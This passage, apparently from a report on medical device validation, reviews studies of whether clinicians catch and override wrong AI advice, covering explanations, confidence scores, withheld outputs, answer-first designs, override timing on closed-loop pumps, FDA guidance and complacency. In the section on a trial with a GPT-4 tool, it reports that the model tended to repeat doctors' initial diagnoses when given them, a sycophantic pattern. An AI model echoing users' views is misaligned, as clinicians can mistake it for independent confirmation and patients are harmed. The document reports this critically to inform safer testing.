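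The studies also differ in whether clinicians had just formed their own judgement. The intensive care doctors wrote down a dose minutes before they saw the AI's, while Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw the AI's suggestion as they read. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first. The pathology experts had given their own answers weeks earlier, which probably protected them less than a fresh judgement would have.

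*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy under both labels. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice, and a study needs a group that receives human advice to tell the two apart.

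Experience helps in some of these studies, but not clearly in others. In mammography, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* also links experience to less reliance on the AI. In the intensive care study, senior doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses and junior doctors 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups differed more clearly in how often they asked for a second opinion, which juniors did 70% of the time and seniors 28%. If a senior colleague is available, asking could make up for much of what juniors miss. Although each comparison is within a single study, researchers can't assign experience at random, so senior doctors may differ from juniors in other ways, such as their familiarity with AI.

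Software can reduce skilled readers' accuracy more than that of weaker readers. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers worst at telling cancers from normal images, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. Strong readers find more cancers on their own, so they have more correct answers to abandon when the software marks nothing. An average over all readers could hide that loss, and a manufacturer that tested only junior staff might miss it.

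## Whether explanations, warnings and withheld advice help clinicians catch errors

If clinicians miss too many errors in a test, the manufacturer can try changing the software or the training. The software could give reasons for its recommendations, show how confident the model is, hide outputs that are likely to be wrong, or ask clinicians for their own answer first. Training could teach them how the model tends to fail. Any of these measures might help clinicians tell wrong advice from right. But it might instead make them warier of all advice, so that they override correct recommendations more often, or more trusting of it, so that they miss more errors.

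### Explanations

An explanation should let a doctor check the AI's reasoning. If the software recommends a high dose, for example, she can read why, notice that the reasons don't fit the patient and refuse the dose. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in 19 of the 38 doctors from the simulated intensive care ward.

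The screen with the recommended doses also showed four explanations, one in each corner. One described how much better the model rated its recommendation than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death. A third listed the five pieces of patient data that mattered most, and the last showed the three past cases that had most influenced the model. The doctors wore glasses with one camera facing the room and two facing their eyes. The researchers used the recordings to count fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

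Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 and 75, a difference that could be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to detect a real difference, so doctors may have looked at the explanations somewhat more often when the advice was unsafe.

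The doctors looked at the explanations three to six times as much as expected by chance, given the size of each panel, but they may not have concentrated very hard. People usually blink less when they concentrate, and these doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI material, compared with 12 times while looking at the patient, monitor or chart.

Each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so doctors couldn't have identified an unsafe dose from the explanations alone. Because every doctor saw the explanations, the experiment can't show whether doctors would have stopped fewer unsafe doses without them.

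In an earlier trial, from 2023, the explanations did contain a clue to the error. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure, a sudden and severe breathing problem. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. Half the clinicians saw only the AI's rating of how likely each cause was. The others also saw a heatmap colouring the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model.

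The team deliberately trained some of the models to be biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that one of these models rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Michigan Engineering published a heatmap highlighting the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, because the team had trained that model to predict age. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so a clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to distrust the rating.

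Without AI, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73%. Biased ratings lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The 95% confidence interval for the heatmaps' effect ranged from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain, and even a 7.2-point gain would not have fully offset the 11.3-point loss. Accurate models raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. These estimates are too imprecise to show that heatmaps reduced needless overrides.

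Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that the clinician has to understand what the explanation means. For example, a clinician who sees bright vertebrae on a heatmap still has to work out that the model is estimating the patient's age.

Explanations could do harm if clinicians treat the presence of one as a sign of good advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Physicians using a language model were also more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong, when a source supported them. If explanations generally work like this, clinicians will override correct advice less often but will also fail to override wrong advice more often. Total accuracy would still rise if the AI is usually right.

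Studies that report only total accuracy can't rule this out. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was too small to distinguish from chance, and it could have occurred even if the surgeons caught no more of the AI's errors.

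Marking the area an AI has flagged may help clinicians catch its errors more than explaining why the AI flagged it. In a trade column, Watts describes a 2023 pilot study by Bernstein and colleagues in which radiologists read chest X-rays with AI results that were sometimes wrong. According to Watts, a box around the suspicious area improved their performance even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because they could check one spot and dismiss it. He gives no figures. A box also can't help with a tumour the AI has missed, because the software won't have marked it.

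The same study found that radiologists were less likely to follow a wrong result if they had been told that the software would delete its findings whenever they disagreed, rather than keep them in the patient's record. Watts suggests that a permanent record of disagreement makes radiologists worry about having to justify themselves later. Making disagreement easier could also lead them to reject more correct results, so a team that tries this should count overrides of both correct and wrong results.

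### Confidence scores and warnings

In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees worried that AI would present wrong conclusions with great certainty. One surgeon said that he can usually hear the uncertainty in a junior doctor's voice. He added that an AI may give a wrong answer with confidence, and a junior doctor may not feel able to question it. A confidence score is meant to show clinicians when to check more carefully, but this works only if the model's scores are lower when it is wrong. If the sepsis adviser showed 95% confidence in an unsafe dose, the score would give the doctor another reason to accept it.

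Clinicians also have to use the score sensibly. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarises a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but using it didn't improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. Uncertain advice made their performance worse, so they apparently didn't ignore it.

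Warnings worked better in the 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1, where doctors who saw cues about how far to trust the advice scored higher than those who didn't. However, the gain was in the total score, so the doctors may have rejected more wrong advice or made better use of sound advice. Whether a hospital would see the same gain depends on how well a real product can identify the outputs that need a warning.

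### Withholding doubtful advice

If uncertain advice does harm, the software could withhold it and leave the decision to the clinician, an approach called selective prediction. Researchers usually estimate its benefit by assuming that clinicians who receive no advice will decide as they would have without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025).

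The clinicians again dealt with acute respiratory failure, but now decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD. Each clinician worked through nine written cases, the first three without AI. In the other six, the AI scored each possible cause from 0 to 100. In three of those six, the researchers had identified at least one score as likely to mislead. They showed these scores to 125 clinicians. For the other 134, they replaced each of these scores with the message "the model defers to you" and still showed the rest.

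The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's score was likely to mislead. About 90% of those scores were wrong.

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Misleading score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatment, among patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatment, among patients who didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

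The rows come from separate statistical models, so they don't add up exactly. Misleading scores lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them recovered 5 points. The remaining 7-point gap wasn't statistically significant, so the true recovery could be larger. The researchers compared each AI condition with no AI but didn't compare the AI conditions with each other, so the 5-point recovery is also uncertain.

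Withholding the scores returned needless treatment to its level without AI, but missed treatment stayed as high as when clinicians saw the scores. For patients who needed treatment, a misleading score usually rated the condition as unlikely. Missed treatment was therefore about as common when clinicians were told the model was deferring as when a score falsely reassured them. In acute respiratory failure, missed treatment may be more harmful than needless treatment.

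Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. To reach the AI cases, everyone in that group had to select the statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but this doesn't prove that they understood it or remembered it later. The visible scores may also have drawn clinicians' attention. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily. The study can't separate these explanations, and both could be true.

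When the software withholds an output, the clinician has nothing to override, so missed overrides fall to zero by definition. A team that counted only missed overrides would record a complete success while more patients went untreated than without AI. Teams should therefore compare clinicians' final treatment decisions with those made without AI, and report missed and needless treatment separately.

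The test also needs cases in which the system abstains on a treatment the patient needs. For example, the sepsis adviser might recommend a fluid dose but abstain on the vasopressor because the blood pressure readings are unreliable. If the patient is in shock, the correct response is to check the pressure another way and start the vasopressor. A doctor who gives only the fluid has failed a critical task, even though the system made no wrong recommendation.

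The test should use the product's own method of deciding when to withhold an output. Jabbour and colleagues chose which scores to withhold by looking at the patients' known diagnoses, which a product in use can't do. A real system will show some wrong outputs and withhold some right ones. Clinicians who believe the system withholds doubtful outputs may also trust the ones it shows too much.

### Asking clinicians to answer first

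A clinician who has already reached a decision can compare it with the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 US doctors with a customised version of the language model GPT-4, varying whether the AI or the doctor answered first. In the first-opinion group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis of a written case before giving their own. In the second-opinion group, 43 doctors answered first, then gave the AI the case and their answers. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, then list where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

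The first-opinion group scored 85%. The second-opinion group scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% after. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

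This result doesn't show that seeing the AI's answer first is safer. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored nearly 90%, so doctors could raise their scores by following it more closely, even if they corrected fewer of its errors.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that clinicians and AI did better together when the clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. This result also concerns overall performance and does not show how often clinicians caught errors.

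In the second-opinion group, the scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors consulted the AI and fell in 12 (8%). The researchers also mention a doctor in the first-opinion group who noticed and corrected the AI's claim that a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F had a fever, when the usual threshold is 100.4°F. The trial wasn't designed to count how many other doctors left such mistakes uncorrected.

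When doctors answered first, their answers also influenced the AI. All three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list in 48% of 29 sampled cases where it had received the doctor's answers, and in 3% of 29 matched cases where it had not. Everett and colleagues connect this with language models' tendency to agree with their users. A doctor who starts with the wrong diagnosis may then see the AI repeat it and mistake this for independent confirmation.

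Without recruiting participants, a manufacturer can test whether a doctor's answer changes the software's output by running each case with a correct answer attached and again with a wrong one. It could also design the software to finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer.

### Training clinicians about the model's failures

Training requires no change to the software, so a manufacturer may be tempted to use it for problems that the design hasn't solved. FDA wants evidence that such training works. Jabbour and colleagues found a hint that familiarity with these tools helps. Among the 78 clinicians who had used decision support software before, withholding the misleading scores fully restored accuracy, and the rate of missed treatment was only 2 percentage points higher than without AI. Among the 181 who had not, the rate was 13 points higher than without AI.

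But the researchers didn't assign that experience at random. The experienced clinicians were older and more likely to be doctors, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally. The trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan doesn't settle the matter either, because it had no untrained group.

The team could test the training by randomly assigning doctors to the standard course or to one that also teaches the model's known failures, then testing both groups on planted errors at least several days later. Some errors should be of kinds the course didn't mention, because a doctor who has learned that the sepsis adviser overlooks fluid given in the ambulance may catch that error but trust the software too much elsewhere. The test also needs sound recommendations for patients who resemble the examples in the course, because doctors warned about leaking heart valves might start refusing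 vasopressors to patients with valve disease who need them.

### Ratings and planted errors

Manufacturers can easily collect evidence that clinicians like a safety feature. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes interviews by Hassan and colleagues in which clinicians regarded the ability to understand and override the AI's conclusion as a nonnegotiable safety feature. In the study by Nagendran and colleagues, intensive care doctors rated explanations in general at 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness. But for each of the four types of explanation, the researchers found no correlation between a doctor's rating and how often that doctor looked at it.

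Everett and colleagues' participants were even more positive. In both groups, at least 95% enjoyed using the tool, would use it in their daily work and said its recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses. However, a doctor who feels more confident after wrong advice is probably less likely to check it.

Ratings are still useful in a formative test, because clinicians are unlikely to read an explanation they find confusing. But to claim that a measure reduces missed overrides, the manufacturer has to compare clinicians who have it with clinicians who don't, and give both groups planted errors as well as sound advice. The measure has worked if clinicians who have it stop more unsafe doses without stopping more safe ones.

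Such a comparison needs far more people than a usual validation test. Suppose 70% of doctors catch a particular unsafe dose without an explanation and 85% catch it with one. If each doctor sees that error once, the team needs about 120 doctors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The team could use written cases for this comparison, then use the smaller simulation to check that doctors notice and understand the explanation at the bedside. Until the manufacturer has such evidence, it shouldn't list the explanation in the use-related risk analysis as a control against unsafe doses.

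## Intervening in time and carrying out the override

Most studies of whether clinicians recognise AI errors end when the clinician gives an answer, so they can't show whether the override would have come in time or changed the patient's treatment.

Suppose a closed-loop pump keeps raising a patient's vasopressor dose because its pressure sensor hangs too high. The error becomes detectable when a separate cuff on the patient's arm shows high blood pressure while the dose is climbing. A doctor notices the conflict, decides that the pump is wrong and turns the dose down. The patient remains at risk until the extra drug wears off and the blood pressure falls.

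A study team can time most of these events from video and the pump's log, but it has to infer when the doctor notices the error from an outward sign, such as a second look at the cuff reading or a question to the nurse. Without such a sign, the team should report noticing and deciding as one interval. Timing also needs a definite start. Planting a false reading provides one, because the team then knows exactly when the error became detectable. In the nursing simulation described in *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, for example, an attacker took over the monitors one after another, and each showed a critically low blood pressure that didn't match the patient's condition.

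### Setting the intervention window

The team should set the intervention window by estimating how quickly the wrong dose could cause a specific harm, such as fluid backing up into the lungs. An average patient is a poor basis for this estimate. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends that manufacturers consider worst-case as well as normal clinical conditions, and allow for the delay between a change in dose and the patient's response.

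The time available to intervene starts only when a clinician could detect the error, which may be well after the pump makes it. If the blood pressure cuff takes a reading every five minutes and the overdose can do harm in four, the harm may come before a clinician can detect the error. When that happens, no doctor could act in time, so the manufacturer would need to add an automatic dose limit or make the cuff take readings more often.

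For some emergencies, clinicians already have a time limit based on patient outcomes. Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, used a two-minute limit for starting cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). They cite research in which 17.1% of patients survived if CPR began within two minutes, compared with 14.7% if it began later. The difference is modest and CPR can still work after two minutes, so the limit is a judgement about how much delay is acceptable. A manufacturer that sets its own time limit has to make a similar judgement and explain it.

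### An override that comes 15 seconds late

Suppose the window for the vasopressor pump is 180 seconds. The times below are invented.

| Interval | Duration | Time since the error became detectable |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor notices the conflict | 70 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Doctor decides to intervene | 40 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Doctor operates the control | 25 seconds | 135 seconds |
| Extra drug wears off | 60 seconds | 195 seconds |

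The doctor made no mistake, but she completed the override 15 seconds late. The drug takes 60 seconds to wear off, so she had to finish using the control by 120 seconds, and she finished at 135. If evaluators scored only whether she noticed the error, made the right decision and used the right control, they would record three successes.

The manufacturer can recover the time in several ways.

| Design change | Effect | Total time and window |
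|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the dose and the cuff pressure rise together | Noticing falls from 70 to 40 seconds | 165 of 180 seconds |
| Dose, cuff pressure and target pressure on one screen | Deciding falls from 40 to 25 seconds | 180 of 180 seconds |
| One marked button that restores the last rate a clinician approved | Operating the control falls from 25 to 10 seconds | 180 of 180 seconds |
| Cap on how fast the pump can raise the dose | Window grows from 180 to 240 seconds | 195 of 240 seconds |

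The combined screen or the single button would bring the total to exactly 180 seconds, leaving no margin. Adding the alarm would leave a margin of 45 seconds. The cap alone would leave the same margin without making the doctor any faster. But the alarm may sound for harmless rises in pressure, someone may press the button by accident, and the cap would slow an increase that a patient in shock needs. Telling doctors to decide faster is also risky, because in *Stuck on Suggestions* a time limit made the errors that followed wrong AI advice larger.

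A time margin based on the average doctor won't protect patients when a doctor responds slowly. In the first round of Hübler and colleagues' simulation, teams took 58 seconds on average to start chest compressions, but one team took 106. Researchers should therefore report the slowest override and the share not completed in time, as well as the average.

### Intervening too early or too often

Intervening early can also do harm. If a patient in septic shock coughs and their blood pressure briefly jumps, a doctor who cuts the vasopressor at once may cause a dangerous drop in pressure a minute later. The pressure may also drop too far if the pump has already reduced the dose and the doctor reduces it again before the first reduction takes effect.

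Studies of insulin dosing give some evidence on needless intervention, although the dosing rules weren't AI. In *Prospective evaluation of a dynamic insulin infusion algorithm*, hospital staff departed from the recommended infusion rate about a fifth of the time under both an older and a newer set of rules. Under the newer rules, 40% of marked episodes of low blood sugar followed a departure, about twice what one would expect if departures made no difference. Under the older rules, only 8% did. The link is therefore inconsistent, and staff may also have departed from the rules more often when a patient was already unstable.

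Clinicians may step in early because they can't see soon enough whether a dose is working. *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control* reports that intensive care nurses overrode recommended insulin rates more often in the second trial than in the first. The average time between blood sugar measurements had risen from 1.1 to 2.1 hours. The researchers suggest that nurses lacked trust in the recommendations, especially over the longer interval.

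A test of a closed-loop device needs some cases in which the right response is to watch and wait. If the doctor intervenes in one of these, the team records a needless override and notes how the override affected the simulated patient.

### Carrying out the override

Once the doctor decides to stop the automatic dosing, she has six things to do. The errors below are examples of what a team might see.

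| Step | What the doctor has to do | Typical use error |
|---|---|---|
| Find the control | Locate the control that ends automatic dosing | Silences the alarm and thinks the pump has stopped |
| Operate it | Select manual mode and confirm | Walks away before answering the confirmation message |
| Confirm that the system has stopped | Check the mode and the actual flow rate | Assumes that dosing stopped when the message closed |
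| Take over treatment | Set a safe rate and watch the patient | Stops the vasopressor completely, or misplaces a decimal point |
| Tell the team | Say that the pump is in manual mode and who is adjusting it | Leaves the nurse believing that the pump still adjusts the dose |
| Check that automation stays off | Look again after an alarm clears or another doctor takes over | Misses the pump's return to automatic mode with the sensor still in the wrong place |

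Several of these errors involve confusion about the pump's mode, which determines how the pump responds to what the user does. In automatic mode, for instance, a number typed into the pump might set the target blood pressure, while in manual mode the same number might set the dose. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, an analysis of incident reports, includes a case in which a staff member was unfamiliar with a pump's operating mode and accidentally gave the patient an extra dose.

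Mode confusion can also leave nobody adjusting a patient's treatment. If a sensor comes loose, a closed-loop pump may switch to a fallback mode and deliver a fixed dose. A nurse who thinks the pump is still responding to the patient's blood pressure may not notice that the patient now needs a higher dose. FDA recommends that the device indicate to users its current mode, why the mode changed and what they need to do.

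A doctor can also use a control without realising that it has no effect. Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system based on dynamic predictors*, asked 20 anaesthesiologists, including trainees, to treat a simulated patient who lost two litres of blood in 20 minutes. A week later, the doctors repeated the exercise, but a closed-loop program controlled the fluid and their own fluid orders had no effect. Their drug orders still affected the patient. Rinehart and colleagues report that the doctors did not know the program was in use.

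The researchers weren't testing whether doctors would notice, and the doctors had little reason to be suspicious because the program kept the patient's circulation steadier than they had. But the experiment illustrates why doctors shouldn't treat a patient's improvement as proof that a command worked. A study team could test this step by making a stop command fail and recording whether participants check the flow rate.

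To take over safely, the doctor also needs to know what the device has been doing. FDA suggests showing how much drug the device gave automatically, the recent vital signs and the reason for the change of mode. If a nurse has given extra vasopressor by hand before automation resumes, the pump's calculations will be wrong unless someone enters that dose, so FDA recommends that the device prompt the user to enter it.

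### What studies of takeover have measured

The most detailed timings come from Hübler and colleagues' study of surgical robots. These aren't AI systems, because a surgeon controls them from a console, but in an emergency staff have to detach the robot's arms from the patient (undocking) to get full access for resuscitation. Six teams each ran a simulated emergency three times in ordinary operating theatres. A few minutes into each run, the monitor showed ventricular fibrillation, a heart rhythm that pumps no blood.

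The first simulation was unannounced. The researchers then taught the teams an emergency procedure and repeated the simulation the same day. They ran a third simulation, also unannounced, three to five months later, with some changes to the teams.

| Average time | First round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the emergency to the start of undocking | 18.5 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| Undocking | 29.7 seconds | 33.0 seconds |
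| From the start of the emergency to chest compressions | 58.2 seconds | 31.8 seconds |

Undocking took no less time after training, but teams saved time by starting sooner. In three of the third-round runs, they began compressions before finishing undocking. More teams also announced the emergency as the procedure required, 83% in the third round compared with 33% in the first. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the study had no group that repeated the simulation without the training.

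The study compared two robots, and its results show why a team should time the whole override. Staff undocked one in 21 seconds on average and the other in 41, but compressions began at about the same time with both. With the slower robot, staff often started compressions after removing the instruments but before detaching all the arms. Timing only the undocking would have made the slower robot look more dangerous than it was in these simulations.

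Other research on robotic surgery also suggests that teams lose time through poor coordination. The review *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes 20 simulations by Zattoni and colleagues of an emergency change from robotic to open surgery. Practice cut the time needed by 55%, and 70% of the errors arose because the team had no clear order of tasks. Many hospitals may not have set that order in advance, since *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) reports no widely adopted standard protocol. Staff may not learn it from experience either. In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI*, only 7 of 25 theatre staff had encountered an emergency undocking.

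We can learn less from the ventilator studies. *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings, patient outcomes*, a systematic review, covers six commercially available closed-loop modes. Several were associated with fewer manual interventions, but researchers had seldom reported adverse events. Fewer interventions could mean that the ventilator needed less correction, or that staff failed to correct it when they should have. The same uncertainty applies to *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients*, which found that the automatic mode could run for 95% of total ventilation time. Two of its authors work for the manufacturer.

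*Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* says that researchers have "largely overlooked" the need for anaesthesiologists to switch modes by hand. *Smart agent system for insulin infusion protocol management* tested 20 critical care nurses in a simulation. They made dose errors 17% of the time when they calculated doses by hand, and none with the software. The study measured errors, speed, workload, trust and usability, so it doesn't show whether the nurses would have stopped the software if it had been wrong.

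None of these studies timed clinicians as they took over from an AI system that was giving the wrong treatment. The robot studies timed a takeover, but the cardiac arrest was obvious from the monitor and there was no AI error to recognise. Festor and colleagues' sepsis simulation included wrong AI recommendations but gave the doctors no pump to stop. The maker of an AI-controlled pump can't simply add the results of the two kinds of study, because a doctor who has spent a minute doubting the AI may operate the controls differently from a team responding to a cardiac arrest.

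### What FDA expects of closed-loop devices

FDA's 2023 guidance directly addresses devices that rely on a clinician to step in. If a fallback mode needs a response from the user, manufacturers should consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and verify that users can do what the device requires. If the labelling includes instructions to recognise an unsafe condition and intervene, human factors results should show that "reliance on user intervention constitutes an adequate risk control measure". FDA comes closer to asking for an override test here than in its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, although the 2023 guidance isn't binding and gives no maximum reaction time.

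FDA also warns that a closed-loop device can hide a patient's decline. The device may keep a measurement normal by giving more and more treatment, so the alarm that would alert staff never sounds. Rinehart and colleagues say that during a slow, steady bleed, their own fluid program would keep replacing the lost blood with fluid until the patient died of anaemia, unless a doctor realised that the patient needed blood. A test of such a device should therefore include a case in which the controlled measurement looks normal and the warning sign is the amount of treatment the patient has received.

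Simulation may not be enough, because FDA considers errors in the use of automation hard to predict. The agency suggests that manufacturers consider testing during actual use, and that devices log mode changes, users' inputs and the number of clinician interventions. Manufacturers could then compare overrides on the ward with those in the test, although someone would still have to judge whether each override was needed.

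The guidance offers no specific recommendations on machine learning, the method behind most current medical AI, so it's unclear how a manufacturer should choose the AI errors that users have to catch. FDA advises manufacturers to discuss the design and testing of control algorithms that use machine learning with the agency.

### Pressure from colleagues and fear of liability

A doctor who has decided to stop a dose may still change their mind if a colleague objects. Festor and colleagues tested this in one of the two unsafe cases that each doctor saw. After the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's dose, a nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change their mind. Of the 38 doctors, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had meant to stop the dose but agreed to let it run.

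The nurse persuaded two of the 38 doctors (5%), but with so few doctors the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 18%. About half the doctors were junior, so this is roughly one junior in nine. A consultant who insisted on following the AI would probably persuade more. The nurse's arguments covered the technology's benefits, its limitations and the legal position. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on these points might have prevented the two changes of mind, but they didn't test this.

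The actor playing the nurse in a validation test should normally stay neutral. A manufacturer could study pressure from colleagues separately, with an actor who sometimes argues for an unsafe dose and sometimes against a safe one. Otherwise, doctors who never listen to colleagues would have an advantage.

Fear of liability may also lead doctors to follow advice they think is wrong. Suppose a doctor believes there is a 70% chance that a lower dose would be better for the patient, but the AI recommends a higher one. If she follows the AI and the patient is harmed, she can say that she relied on an approved system. If she rejects the advice and the patient is harmed, the record will show that she ignored a warning. She may therefore choose the dose she considers worse to protect herself. This isn't automation bias, because she has judged the evidence correctly and hasn't overestimated the AI.

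The argument is most convincing when the advice is doubtful rather than absurd, because few doctors would think they could defend a tenfold overdose. Deferring may not protect the doctor, since she remains responsible for the final decision and a court could blame her for following bad advice. But her behaviour depends on what she believes about the law, even if she is mistaken. There is little direct evidence of how often doctors defer for this reason. The argument fits Bernstein and colleagues' finding that radiologists followed wrong results less often if no record of the disagreement would remain, although the radiologists may have had other reasons.

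Participants in a simulation can't be sued over their decisions, so a test probably underestimates how often clinicians follow advice they believe is wrong for fear of a lawsuit. The test version should at least keep any product feature that might encourage this, such as requiring a written reason for rejecting advice but not for accepting it. In the interview, the team could ask, "Would anything have made that decision harder at work?" A doctor who knowingly defers may need a hospital policy that supports reasonable overrides, or a product that requires the same record whether she accepts or rejects the advice.

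### When asking a senior colleague counts as success

A junior doctor who isn't sure about a dose is often right to call someone more experienced. In Festor and colleagues' study, junior doctors stopped 79% of unsafe doses themselves, or 94% if requests for a senior opinion count as successes. But senior doctors stopped only 83% themselves. If they stopped the same share of the doses that juniors referred to them, the combined figure would be about 91%. It could be higher or lower, because the cases that juniors refer may be easier or harder than average.

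Whether calling a senior colleague protects the patient depends mainly on what happens while the junior doctor waits for an answer. In the example with the 180-second window, she decided to act after 110 seconds. If she calls and leaves the pump running, a two-minute wait will use up the remaining 70 seconds. If she first returns the pump to a safe rate, she has protected the patient and can discuss the next step calmly. If the software only gives advice, a call can count as a success as long as delaying treatment isn't dangerous.

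The team should record separately the doctors who stopped the dose alone, those who made the patient safe before calling the senior colleague, and those who called while the dose was still running. The senior colleague should be only as available as in real practice, because an actor who answers every call at once and always rejects the dose would make the product look safer than it is on a night shift. If the product is safe only when junior doctors have support, the manufacturer should say so in the product's intended use. Festor and colleagues suggest such a restriction for some tools.

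### Why saying "I would stop it" is weaker evidence

The doctors in Festor and colleagues' study only said what they would do, and they had no time limit. They did not have to find a control, check that it had worked or choose a safe rate to replace the AI's.

Such an answer can also be fragile, since the two junior doctors intended to stop the dose but gave in when the nurse argued with them. The stated rate is therefore best read as an approximate upper limit on how often doctors would stop an unsafe dose at the bedside. If 83% of doctors say they would stop an unsafe dose, and 90% of those would manage to do it in time, the patient would be protected in about 75% of cases. None of the studies described here measured that second percentage for an AI dosing system, so a manufacturer that relies on doctors to stop unsafe doses should test them with a working pump and count an override as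 successful only if the log shows a safe flow rate in time.

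## Automation complacency, and why short tests can miss it

Automation complacency develops as people use a reliable system, and most validation sessions end too soon for that to happen. A doctor who stops an unsafe dose in a simulation with a working pump has shown that she can do it, but she may still fail to stop one at work, after months in which the pump has been right every time she looked.

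### How reliable automation reduces checking

A nurse who cuts back on comparing a closed-loop pump's pressure reading with the cuff on the patient's arm usually does so because each comparison takes a couple of minutes, other patients need her, and the two readings have always agreed. Going from hourly checks to one a shift does no harm until the sensor slips an hour after her only check and the pump delivers the wrong dose for most of the shift.

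Missed errors also make the system look better than it is. Suppose the software is wrong in 1 case in 500 and a doctor catches half of its errors. Unless somebody tells her about the rest, she sees one error in every 1,000 cases and thinks the software is twice as reliable as it is. If she then relaxes and catches only a quarter, it will seem four times as reliable as it is.

Some outputs are hard to check, even for a clinician who wants to. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a 2026 commentary on software that writes up consultations, points out that clinicians have to detect omissions and changes of emphasis that may not be apparent from the generated text. To notice a missing allergy, for example, a doctor has to remember the conversation or check another record of it, because rereading the note won't reveal the omission.

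### The experiments behind the idea

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

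When participants had other work to do while monitoring automation, those whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so the failures were easy enough to see.

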